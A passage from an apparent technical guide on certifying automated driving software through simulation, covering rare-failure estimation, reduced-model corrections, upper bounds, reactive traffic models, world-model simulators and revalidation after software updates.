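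*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of error can be large and go undetected. Its example has one normally distributed random quantity, with failures at both ends. Suppose the quantity is crosswind, and the vehicle fails when a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or one from the right exceeds 3. The true failure probability is 0.00138. A developer who has found only the failures on the left might centre the simulated winds on gusts of 4 standard deviations from that side. The chance that a simulated gust then reaches the failures on the right is about 1 in 800 billion. The estimate settles at 0.000032, about 44 times too low, and more runs make it look more precise.

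The researchers also tested existing methods on a two-parameter problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal curve found only one region and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting, which is closely related to subset simulation, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method performed well with two normal curves, but a developer doesn't usually know how many failure regions there are.

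Subset simulation misses a failure region when the first-level results don't indicate that it exists. Suppose the software fails to detect motorcycles at one angle but handles all other angles easily. Motorcycle cut-ins at neighbouring angles have comfortable margins, so the first threshold discards them, and all later levels explore cars that cut in with short gaps.

Several checks can reveal an overlooked region:

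- The average weight over all runs, including passes, should be close to 1. A much lower average shows that the simulation hardly visits a large part of traffic. But an overlooked region lowers the average only by its own share of traffic, which in the crosswind example is 0.1%.
- Independent repetitions should agree to within their stated errors. For subset simulation, the developer can also trace the final failures back to their starting scenarios. If all of them descend from two of the original 100, the other regions may have died out by chance.
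- A different method should give a similar answer. In a driving test by Arief and colleagues, two other methods gave higher estimates than multilevel splitting and the single normal curve, which the researchers took as evidence that these two were too low.
- A thousand ordinary random runs show where the near misses are. In the crosswind example, about 23 of them have gusts beyond 2 standard deviations from each side, so low margins appear on both. This works only if the margin shrinks gradually as a failure approaches.

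Drawing a fixed share of the runs directly from the traffic distribution is a sensible precaution. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and the 3/n rule applied to those runs bounds the rate of failures that the other runs could have missed. However, none of the checks would reliably find the motorcycle failures, because they are rare and occur without warning.

Newer methods sample from several regions at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with a mixture of importance distributions that it adapts in a few rounds. In numerical examples, the method accurately estimated failure probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, and its advantage over two competing methods grew as failures became rarer. However, 10⁻⁵ is still a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ allowed for each cut-in under the invented division of the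 risk target, and the examples are reliability problems, not driving software.

### Correcting the reduced model's rate

A reduced model is fast enough for random sampling, but its failure rate is not the detailed model's. Paired runs can correct it. The developer estimates the reduced model's failure rate from many runs and adds the average difference between the two models' verdicts in a smaller number of paired runs:

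p̂ = (failure rate in N reduced runs) + (average of D − R in n paired runs).

D is 1 if the detailed model fails and 0 if it passes, and R is defined the same way for the reduced model. D − R is therefore +1 for a missed failure, −1 for a spurious failure, and 0 when the models agree.

Suppose that 1,000,000 reduced runs give a failure rate of 0.0020, and that a separate 10,000 paired runs contain 8 missed and 3 spurious failures. The average difference is (8 − 3)/10,000 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 0.0025. Its variance is the sum of two parts:

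- The reduced runs contribute 0.0020 × 0.9980/1,000,000 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁹.
- The pairs contribute (11/10,000 − 0.0005²)/10,000 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.000335, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.0018 to 0.0032. If the developer had used only the 10,000 detailed runs and found the same rate, the standard error would have been √(0.0025 × 0.9975/10,000) ≈ 0.0005.

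The estimate is not biased towards the reduced model, however poor that model is, because on average R cancels and only D remains. A poor model causes more disagreements, which increase the standard error. With 40 missed and 35 spurious failures, the estimate would still be 0.0025, but its standard error would be about 0.0009, and the developer would do better to ignore the reduced model. Reporting the reduced model's rate of 0.0020 on its own would be much worse, because it is about a fifth too low and its standard error of only 0.00004 would make it look very precise.

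The method saves time only if the reduced model is fast enough. Detailed runs alone would reach the same precision with about 22,300 runs, so the correction saves 12,300 detailed runs, or four days of computing at 28 seconds per run. To finish the reduced runs within those four days, the reduced model must be about 80 times faster than the detailed one. Using a tenth as many reduced runs raises the standard error only to 0.00036 and lowers the required speed-up to about 12. The reduced simulators in the SimFusion study were at most four times faster, which would be too slow in either case.

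The pairs must be a random sample of traffic. Scenarios found by searching for danger contain far too many disagreements, so using them without weights would make the correction wrong. Rare failures are harder to estimate. If 10,000 pairs contain no disagreement, the formula gives the correction a standard error of zero, but by the 3/n rule up to 0.03% of cut-ins could still be missed failures. For a target of one in a million, the developer has to combine the correction with importance sampling. If all 10,000 pairs come from tight cut-ins, which make up a thousandth of cut-ins in traffic, and the models always agree, missed failures among tight cut-ins amount to at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ of all cut-ins. The other cut-ins still need a separate argument.

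### Upper bounds with a guarantee

For approval, a reliable upper bound on the failure rate is more useful than a precise estimate that may be far too low. Arief and colleagues developed Deep-PrAE to compute such a bound. The method assumes that danger is monotone, meaning that if a vehicle passes a scenario, it also passes every milder one. For example, if the vehicle passes a cut-in with a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, it must also pass every cut-in with a longer gap and a lower closing speed.

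The developer first collects passes and failures with any search method and trains a neural network to separate them. The developer then makes the network stricter until it labels a scenario safe only if an observed pass already guarantees that the scenario is safe. The region it labels dangerous therefore contains every real failure and some passes. Next, the method finds the most probable scenarios in each part of this region and uses importance sampling to draw new ones around them. The result estimates the probability of the whole dangerous region, which is an upper bound on the failure rate. This bound still holds if the network is badly trained, but it is higher than it needs to be.

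In the two-parameter problem, the bounds always contained the true value, even for a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. In the driving test, a vehicle followed another whose driver changed acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Random sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. According to Arief and colleagues, Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for random sampling.

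These large savings depend on the monotone assumption, which is doubtful for AI systems. The vehicle in the driving test followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a short formula for keeping a safe distance, and the researchers call even this case only close to monotone. Software that brakes for short gaps and changes lane for longer ones may pass with a gap of 18 metres and fail with one of 20. A neural network that fails to detect a motorcycle at one angle also breaks the assumption, because ordering the angles by danger would not put that one at the extreme.

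Other bounds make no assumption about where the failures lie. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of runs, and discusses inequalities that apply to weighted results from any distribution. One is Hoeffding's inequality. If no weighted result can exceed M, then with 95% confidence

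p ≤ p̂ + M × √(ln 20/(2n)).

In the earlier example, M is 2 and n is 200,000, so the bound is 0.0055, more than five thousand times the estimate of 10⁻⁶. Bennett's inequality, which the paper also discusses, uses the variance and can give much tighter bounds. But the developer then has to justify a value for the variance, and an overlooked region would make the actual variance higher.

### From recorded traffic to crashes per hour

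TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has used road recordings to estimate a crash rate. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) tested a simple adaptive cruise control using 63 hours of recordings, in which 20 drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times. They fitted parameter distributions by kernel density estimation and ran 10,000 random simulations of each scenario type. They then used kernel density estimation again to build an importance distribution from the 200 runs with the lowest time to collision, and used that distribution to estimate the crash probability.

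De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, worked out how uncertain the result was. The errors in the table are standard errors of the crash probability, and the last column assumes that no human driver intervenes:

| Scenario type | Exposure per hour | Crash probability | Error from limited data | Error from limited runs | Crashes per hour |
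|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 | 0.15 |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 | 0.009 |
| Slower car ahead | 4.6 | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 | 0.043 |

For cut-ins, the error from limited data is 15 times the error from limited runs, so even infinitely many simulations would reduce the combined error by only about 0.2%. The recordings contained 297 cut-ins, and crashes happen in the tails of the distributions, where there are hardly any records. The overall uncertainty of the cut-in crash rate is 75% of the rate itself.

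A single recording could visibly change the result. After nearly 37 hours, the recording car, travelling at 27.9 metres per second, approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5, and the estimated risk for scenarios with a slower car ahead rose. But the estimated crash probabilities tended to fall as the researchers added data. The researchers suggest that with few records the method smooths the distributions more, which puts too many scenarios in the dangerous tails.

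To measure the effect of limited data, de Gelder and Op den Camp drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the recordings. Each resample changes the traffic distribution f, which alters only the weights f/g, so they could reweight the existing runs instead of repeating the simulations. A developer can do the same for a country where cut-ins are more aggressive, as long as the original runs cover the new range.

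The 2021 study also estimated the rate of moderate or worse injuries when a simulated human driver could take over. For cut-ins, the rate was 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one injury every 57,000 hours. The driver prevented almost none of the harm in cut-ins but nearly all of it when the vehicle approached a slower car. Limiting the brakes to 3 m/s² made the risk about 50 times higher when the car ahead braked, but the risk in cut-ins stayed within the same order of magnitude.

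Without a driver, the cruise control would crash about once every five hours, so the figures demonstrate the method but don't show how safe modern automated vehicles are. The simulation also had no sensor errors. A much safer vehicle would fail only in rarer, more extreme scenarios, and de Gelder and Op den Camp expect assessing one to take much more data. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a possible source, the data that vehicles upload continuously as they drive, from which scenarios can be extracted.

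The new data would also have to cover more conditions, because the 63 hours came from one route, by day and in good weather. The number of cut-ins per hour varied more than a constant rate would produce, and de Gelder and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on the road, the driver and the time of day.

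## Simulating people who react, and simulators learned from data

A failure rate measured in simulation depends on how the simulated people behave as well as on the vehicle. In a cut-in, the merging driver may carry on, hesitate or speed up, and the driver behind may brake in time or too late. Developers can replay this behavior from recordings, set it with fixed rules, or train a model on recorded traffic to generate it.

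### One cut-in in three kinds of traffic

Suppose that a recording shows a car merging ahead of a human driver who is travelling at 30 metres per second, with a lorry 20 metres behind at the same speed. The merging car soon speeds up, so the human hardly slows down and the lorry driver never brakes. The system under test is more cautious. It brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds and then holds 22 metres per second. What happens next depends on the simulated lorry:

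| Traffic | What the lorry does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Keeps its recorded speed | Collision after 3.5 seconds, at 8 m/s |
| Fixed rule | Brakes at 5 m/s² after one second | The gap stays above 13 metres |
| Learned model | Brakes after a delay like those in the recordings | Collision if the delay exceeds 2.7 seconds |

The collision in the replay is artificial, because a real lorry driver would normally respond to the brake lights. Replay can also hide real collisions. If the system leaves 60 metres to the car ahead where the human left 25, other drivers will move into the space, but replayed drivers can't, because they didn't in the recording. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which describes a public benchmark for simulated traffic, gives this inability to respond as the reason for needing agents that react.

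The remedy is closed-loop simulation, in which the surroundings respond to what the system under test does. The rule-based lorry responds, but always in the same way, so tests with it never show that a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds before braking would hit the vehicle at about 5 m/s. A learned model can include such drivers if the recordings contain them.

The choice of traffic can reverse a comparison between two systems. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based traffic in nuPlan, a planning benchmark, with learned agents. On the harder scenarios, the score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while that of Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The human driver's recorded path scored 68.8 in the rule-based traffic and 85.9 among the learned agents. Since the human completed these drives on real roads, the lower score suggests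 a fault in the rule-based traffic. In one example, a rule-based car at a junction took the right of way whatever the test vehicle did.

### What the recordings leave out

Validating a traffic model is harder than validating a brake model, because certification depends on how people will behave near this system and recordings only show how they behave near human drivers. A model trained on recordings estimates the probability of each reaction given the situation and the vehicle's action, but it has data only for actions that the recorded drivers took. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. For example, if the system sometimes brakes hard for a shadow, which people rarely do, the model has little data for predicting how a lorry driver would respond.

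People may also recognise an automated vehicle by its sensors and treat it differently, even when it moves exactly like a human-driven car. Recordings of ordinary cars cannot show this. The developer needs supervised drives with the system itself, or staged trials with drivers who do not know what will happen. Such data are scarce. If all 40 lorry drivers in a trial begin to brake within 2.7 seconds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of drivers who would react later is still about 7%.

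### How the Waymo benchmark scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge gives a traffic model a map and one second of recorded traffic. The model then produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, including the automated vehicle. For each road user at each moment, the benchmark uses the 32 simulated values of a feature such as speed to estimate a distribution, then calculates the probability of the recorded value under that distribution. If a car brakes in 8 of the 32 versions and the recorded driver braked, the probability is about 25%.

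The 2025 version uses ten features:

- Motion: speed, acceleration, and the rate of turning and its change.
- Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision.
- Map: leaving the road, distance to its edge, and running red lights.

The realism score is a weighted average of several measures and ranges from 0 to 1. Collisions have a larger weight because they are critical to safety, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

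Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. A third-party list, Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, ranks a model named SMART-R1 first with 0.7858, and the top ten scores are within 0.004 of one another. SUMO, a long-established simulator with rule-based drivers, scored 0.653 on the slightly different 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

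Such an average is a poor measure of how a model behaves in rare conflicts. If one scenario in a thousand is a serious conflict, and a model scores zero in those and 0.79 in the rest, its average is only 0.0008 lower than if it had scored 0.79 in all of them. That is close to the difference between first and second place on Wizwand's list. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives a real example, comparing a model trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The model trained on human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, despite a worse collision rate.

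Simulated drivers can also be too good at avoiding collisions. Ordinary recordings contain hardly any collisions, so a model scores well on that feature if its drivers avoid every collision, including those that no person could avoid. Such drivers would prevent collisions that the tested system's mistakes would cause among real drivers, so the estimated failure rate would be too low.

The score also does not test reactions to an unfamiliar driver, because the traffic model controls the automated vehicle too and can coordinate everyone's movements. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) points out that a low score does not show whether the simulated traffic or the simulated automated vehicle is at fault. The study therefore forces the automated vehicle to follow its recorded path and measures how the scores change.

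### Testing the reactions themselves

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, took control of the automated vehicle away from the traffic model. They used a planner to generate paths that differed from the recorded one, for example by braking earlier, merging elsewhere or taking another turn. They then discarded paths that were physically impossible, left the road or required no reaction, and checked the rest by hand. This left 2,636 eight-second scenarios. In 83% of them, replayed traffic collided with the vehicle at least once. This figure does not apply to replay in general, because the researchers selected scenarios that required a reaction.

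The table gives the average number of simulated road users per scenario that collided with the automated vehicle through their own fault:

| Traffic model | Model also controls the automated vehicle | Automated vehicle departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | not tested | 0.98 |
| CTG | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VBD | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MTR | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
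| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All the learned models reacted better than replay. But the collision rate of TrajTok, which won the Waymo challenge in 2025, rose 14-fold when it no longer controlled the automated vehicle, to about one collision every seven scenarios. Realism was also a poor predictor of how well a model reacted. MTR's paths were further from the recorded ones than CTG's were, but MTR had less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG.

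If a developer used TrajTok for certification, many of the collisions would be caused by the simulated traffic. The developer would have to separate these from the system's own failures, and would be tempted to blame the traffic whenever the cause was unclear. Each conflict in the benchmark was also checked only to confirm that reasonable behaviour could avoid it, not to find out how often real drivers would have done so. A model with no collisions might therefore be avoiding conflicts more reliably than real drivers do.

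How quickly simulated drivers react also depends on how often the model updates its plans. The models in the table updated twice a second, so a driver's response to the vehicle braking could be delayed by up to half a second, on top of any reaction time learned from the recordings. Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally improved reactions, although small errors can accumulate faster. In earlier work on the Waymo benchmark, less frequent updates had given better realism scores. Tuning a model for that score could therefore make its drivers slower to react.

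### People who adapt over months

Even a model that reproduces people's reactions perfectly on the day of approval can become wrong as people adapt to the system. Suppose an automated car travels through a city at 14 metres per second, needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so it can stop in about 23 metres. Pedestrians who cross only when the car is at least four seconds away leave it at least 56 metres. If they learn over several months that automated cars always give way, and start to cross when the car is 1.5 seconds away, they leave it only 21 metres and it can no longer stop in time.

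Road users adapt to safety technology. In an experiment in Munich in the 1980s, some taxis in a fleet had anti-lock brakes and others did not. Both groups had about the same accident rate, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. These drivers were adapting to their own cars, so the experiment does not show how much pedestrians or other motorists will adapt to automated vehicles. A trial in which people meet such a vehicle for the first time does not show this either, because it measures their first reaction and not what they do after a hundred encounters.

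Without a reliable forecast, the developer should simulate a range of adaptations and work out which of them would break the safety claim. In the invented division of the risk target, cut-ins may cause 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Suppose that the vehicle fails in 4 of every million very tight cut-ins and in no others:

| How other drivers adapt | Cut-ins per hour | Share that are very tight | One very tight cut-in every | Failures per hour |
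|---|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their distance | 1.5 | 0.05% | 1,333 hours | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| They do not adapt | 2 | 0.1% | 500 hours | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| They cut in somewhat more boldly | 3 | 0.15% | 222 hours | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| They exploit the vehicle's caution | 4 | 0.3% | 83 hours | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The claim holds as long as very tight cut-ins occur less than once every 200 hours. This limit is more useful than a forecast, because the developer can count them in service and act before the rate reaches it.

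If people only do familiar things more often, the developer can reweight existing runs, as in importance sampling. If they do something new, such as stepping out without looking or braking in front of the vehicle as a prank, the developer has to simulate it. The developer can use traffic agents with adjustable boldness for this, but should measure the gaps in traffic these agents actually accept. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), agents set to be aggressive tended to drive faster and overtake more, but in some scenarios they did not behave as intended.

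### Simulators that generate the whole scene

Some simulators also learn to generate the vehicle's sensor data. Reconstruction-based simulators turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene, which the vehicle can view from slightly different positions. Their images get worse as the vehicle moves away from the recorded path. A generative world model is a neural network that predicts, usually as video, how the surroundings will change in response to the vehicle's actions. It does not need a recording of the place or event it simulates.

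Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates both camera and lidar data. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, make the vehicle take a different path from the recorded one, or create events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a research system trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It works in a loop:

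1. The driving system chooses a path.
2. A conventional simulator updates a map with the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians.
3. The world model turns this map, a written description of the conditions and its own earlier images into new camera images.
4. The driving system receives the images and chooses again.

The version with four cameras generates 16 images per camera at a time, which is about half a second of driving, and the simulator keeps the vehicle on its already chosen path until they end. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, this delay, caused by the simulator rather than the vehicle, can let the gap shrink by 4.3 metres before the vehicle can respond to anything new.

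### Invented and suppressed hazards

A world model can create a false hazard, for instance by turning a patch of spray into a pedestrian, or remove a hazard that should be there. In nearly all recorded driving, somebody brakes or swerves in time. A model that has learned this pattern might let a merging car drift back into its lane when the system under test fails to brake, producing a false pass. Developers try to correct this with other data. About 78,000 of the nearly 13 million training samples listed in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) are meant to teach physical cause and effect, including some clips of collisions, but the last stage of training does not use them.

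Errors in appearance can change a verdict even if every vehicle is in the right place. *RECAST* (2026) kept the driving software and the rules that set another car's position the same, and changed only how the simulator drew that car. The outcomes differed, so a collision in such a simulator may be caused by the image.

Good-looking video is not a sign that the model responds correctly. Oefinger and colleagues instructed two open world models, Vista and Epona, to show the view from a car carrying out a given manoeuvre, and used a separate program to identify the manoeuvre in the resulting video. They tested 400 clips with each model:

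| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Manoeuvre matches the instruction | 33% | 54% |
| Average position error stays within 1.8 metres for | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Vista's video was more realistic, but Epona followed instructions better. Guessing among the eight manoeuvres would have matched the instruction 12.5% of the time. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, which is a serious weakness for testing cut-ins, and neither stayed accurate for the four seconds of the braking example in the section on criteria. The comparison involves only two models, and newer ones may do better. It measures whether the video follows the instruction, not whether a real car would have moved that way.

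### When the simulator and the system share their training

NVIDIA also turned the OmniDreams network into a driving system. In a simulator built from 574 reconstructed scenes, its collision rate was 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for an earlier NVIDIA driving model about five times as large. NVIDIA excluded scenes on which the new system had trained. Rear collisions accounted for 3.0 of the 4.2 percentage points. If the cars behind were replaying recordings, many of these collisions may be artificial, like the lorry's.

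Reusing a network in this way saves effort, but it is a problem for certification if the same network, or one trained on the same recordings, also generates the tests. If the recordings contain few motorcycles at night, for example, the simulator may make a motorcycle change lanes as gradually as a car, which is also what the driving system has learned to predict. The system would then pass the test even though both it and the simulator are wrong about real motorcycles. More simulated runs cannot reveal this error, just as paired runs cannot reveal a fault that two simulators share. The developer can reduce the risk by training the simulator on recordings from other places and vehicles, and by repeating critical tests in an independently built simulator, but only observations of real motorcycles can show whether the simulated ones are accurate.

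### What developers have published about validation

Waymo's announcement contains no validation figures, and the technology news site The Decoder noted the absence of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Wayve says that in early studies of its GAIA-3 world model, simulated tests closely matched real driving, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Wayve's claim is hard to assess without knowing how many tests were run and under what conditions.

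*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a more informative check, in which the same driving software received real images and the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed for 99.0% of images. This tests how the images affect driving, not just how they look. But it works only where a real image exists, so it cannot cover the situations that follow when the vehicle leaves the recorded path. The other road users in that simulator follow their recorded movements.

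Independent assessments are cautious. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that no driving world model did well on every measure, and that those with convincing textures often violated physics. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Oefinger and colleagues propose that a developer should first state the conditions and run length for which a world model is valid, make it refuse tests outside those limits, and then show that its results match real ones within them.

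For the last of these steps, they ask for a measured correlation between simulated and real results. A close correlation would help a developer choose the best of several versions of a driving system, but it would not establish the failure rate on the road. If every version failed a tenth as often in the simulator as on the road, the simulator would still rank them correctly.

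## When the certified system learns or is updated

Simulation results describe the version of the driving software that produced them. A developer may replace that version every month, and some systems also change their own behaviour between releases. After any change, the developer has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Frozen, updated and online-learning systems

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a frozen system, training ends before certification and every vehicle runs the same weights. In a periodically updated system, the developer retrains or rewrites the software centrally and sends out a new version. A system with online learning adjusts some of its own parameters while in use, so two initially identical cars can soon behave differently.

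| System | What the authority certifies | What ends the validity of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | One version on stated hardware | A different sensor or computer, or conditions outside those tested |
| Periodically updated | One version at a time | Each new release, except where the developer can show that a piece of evidence still applies |
| Online learning | The initial version, the learning rule and the limits on what it may change | Learning that goes beyond the tested range, or experience unlike that in the tests |

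Even a frozen system may respond differently to the same cut-in on two occasions, because driving software often keeps a memory of the last few seconds and a car may estimate the grip of its tyres as it drives. The tests cover these differences only if they start from the internal states that occur in service, such as a low grip estimate after an hour of rain. The evidence for a frozen system can also become outdated as traffic changes and no longer matches the recordings.

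A system that uses reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error, doesn't necessarily learn online. A developer can train it in a simulator and then freeze it. Cars that upload recordings for central retraining don't learn online either, because their software doesn't change until the next release.

### An assertive update leaves the validation domain

An update can make a reduced model wrong even if the roads, brakes and tyres stay the same, because the new software can drive the vehicle into states where nobody has compared the models.

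Suppose a car 25.5 metres ahead starts to drift towards the automated vehicle's lane, and the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The old release reacts after 0.5 seconds and never brakes harder than 4 m/s². Passengers complain that it slows down for cars that drift without merging, so the new release waits another second to see whether the car is merging. It then brakes at 7.5 m/s².

The reduced model assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. In the detailed model, the deceleration rises by 15 m/s² every second, so reaching 4 m/s² takes 0.27 seconds and reaching 7.5 m/s² takes 0.5 seconds. Against the requirement of a 2-metre gap, the margins are:

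| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the reduced model | +6.0 m | +1.8 m |
| Margin in the detailed model | +4.7 m | −0.6 m |
| Difference | 1.3 m | 2.4 m |

Paired runs with the old release would have supported an error bound of 1.4 metres for closing speeds up to 10 metres per second. Under the transfer rule, the new release's margin of +1.8 metres would count as a pass, even though the new release fails in the detailed model. The bound was correct for the old release only because that release never braked hard.

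The detailed model may have the same problem. If the track tests also covered braking only up to 4 m/s², nobody knows whether the model is accurate at 7.5 m/s², where the nose of the car dips and tilts the camera. A perception-error model may have no data for a merging car seen from 10 metres away, because cars seldom got that close with the old release. A learned traffic model may have little data on how other drivers react to such late braking.

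A developer can look for these problems by recording the states the new release reaches and comparing them with those in the validation runs. The comparison has to cover combinations, such as hard braking on a wet bend. It also has to cover the commands the software sends, because a simplified brake model that cannot exceed 6 m/s² would never show a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², even if the software commanded one.

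### What to repeat after an update

The old evidence about the physical world remains useful within the range where it was collected. Evidence about the software's decisions does not carry over in the same way:

| Evidence | Keep | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria | If the vehicle's functions and operating domain stay the same | If the update adds a function or extends the domain |
| Recorded traffic | Events that do not depend on the vehicle, such as rain | The frequency of cut-ins, if the vehicle now keeps a different distance |
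| Tyre and brake measurements | Within the speeds and forces already measured | For harder braking or sharper steering |
| Perception-error model | If the sensors and perception software are unchanged, at distances and angles already covered | After a change to either, or at new distances and angles |
| Error bound between the models | In states that the old paired runs covered | In all other states |
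| Surrogate for the whole run | Nothing, unless new runs show that it still matches | Training and validation |
| Verdicts and failure rates | Nothing as direct evidence | All of them |

The old results still help the developer choose tests. Every scenario that an earlier release failed belongs in a permanent test set, since an update can bring back an old fault. The developer can also start from an importance-sampling distribution built for the old release. The weights stay correct, but the new release may fail in scenarios that the distribution rarely samples.

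With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the parking function leaves the code for cut-ins untouched. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so teaching it to recognise a lost tyre may make it worse at recognising motorcycles. In a conference paper, the European Union's aviation safety agency says that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process (EASA, 2026). A developer who retrains the perception network therefore has to repeat the motorcycle tests, even if the retraining was meant only to improve tyre recognition.

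### Running the old and new versions side by side

The most direct way to check an update is to run both versions on the same random scenarios and compare the verdicts. Let q be the probability that the old version passes a scenario and the new one fails it, and r the probability of the reverse. Then

p_new = p_old + q − r,

where p_old and p_new are the two failure probabilities. The new version can therefore be worse than the old one by at most q.

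If 30,000 paired runs produce no new failures, the 3/n rule gives q ≤ 3/30,000 = 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, or at most one added failure per 10,000 scenarios in this simulator and for this mix of scenarios. This does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one. The invented division of the risk target permitted a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per cut-in, so the update could have added 10,000 times as many failures as the target allows, undetected.

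When failures are this rare, the old version's test record adds almost nothing. Suppose 300,000 earlier runs without a failure had limited p_old to 10⁻⁵. Adding the two limits gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the new version. But if the new version passed all 30,000 scenarios, those passes alone give a slightly lower limit of 10⁻⁴.

Pairing is much more useful when failures are common, for instance in a set of very tight cut-ins. Suppose the old version fails 300 of 30,000 scenarios, and the new version repairs 3 of these failures but adds 12 others, for a total of 309. Two separate samples of 30,000 could easily differ by 9 failures by chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 24. The paired comparison uses only the 15 scenarios where the verdicts differ. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. The developer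 can also examine the 12 new failures one by one, and may find that they all involve motorcycles.

Some verdicts may also change by chance, so the developer should run the old version twice to measure how often this happens.

Many scenarios can't produce a new failure because the old and new versions behave identically in them. In a repeatable simulator, the developer can check this by feeding the new version the inputs stored from an old run. If its commands match the old ones throughout, a full run would be identical, so the old result still applies. If the versions differ in only one scenario in a thousand, 30,000 full runs of scenarios where they differ, without a new failure, limit q to 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. But finding those 30,000 scenarios takes about 30 million stored runs. The method works better for a changed rule than for a retrained network, which usually produces slightly different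 commands everywhere.

A developer who frequently releases updates has to watch for two further errors. The first is comparing each release only with the previous one. Twelve releases that each raise the failure probability by as much as 10⁻⁴ could together raise it by 1.2 × 10⁻³, so the developer should also compare each release with a fixed earlier version. The second is testing new candidates until one passes. A candidate with q = 10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a new failure, but among 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. An authority therefore needs to know how many candidates the developer tested.

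The old version's road record is even harder to apply to the new version than its simulated record, because the road includes conditions that the simulator omits, and a paired test cannot show how the new version handles them. If the new version keeps a different distance from the car ahead, it will also encounter scenarios at different frequencies from those used in the paired test.

Being certain that a new version is better does not justify treating the old version's record as the new version's. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao found that applying the old system's reliability estimate to the new one can be too optimistic once the new system has run without failure.

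In an invented example, the old version of a system fails either once in a thousand scenarios or once in a million, and both rates are equally likely. An update halves the higher rate to one in 2,000 but leaves the lower rate unchanged. The new version then passes 5,000 scenarios. An assessor who uses the old version's two rates calculates an expected failure probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, because a system that fails once in a thousand scenarios would almost never pass 5,000. With the new version's actual rates, the answer is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, five times higher. A bad system that has improved a little is more likely to pass the test, so passing is weaker evidence that the system has the lower failure rate.

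### Testing a system that keeps learning

A system that learns online may change without a new release to test. A vehicle that fails in its second year may have parameters that no other vehicle has ever had. The developer therefore has to show that every version the learning can produce is safe, or that unsafe versions are sufficiently unlikely.

One approach is to simulate the learning. Each simulated vehicle starts from the certified version, drives through thousands of hours of varied traffic and learns as it would in service. The developer periodically freezes a copy and tests it on dangerous scenarios, because ordinary driving would include few of them.

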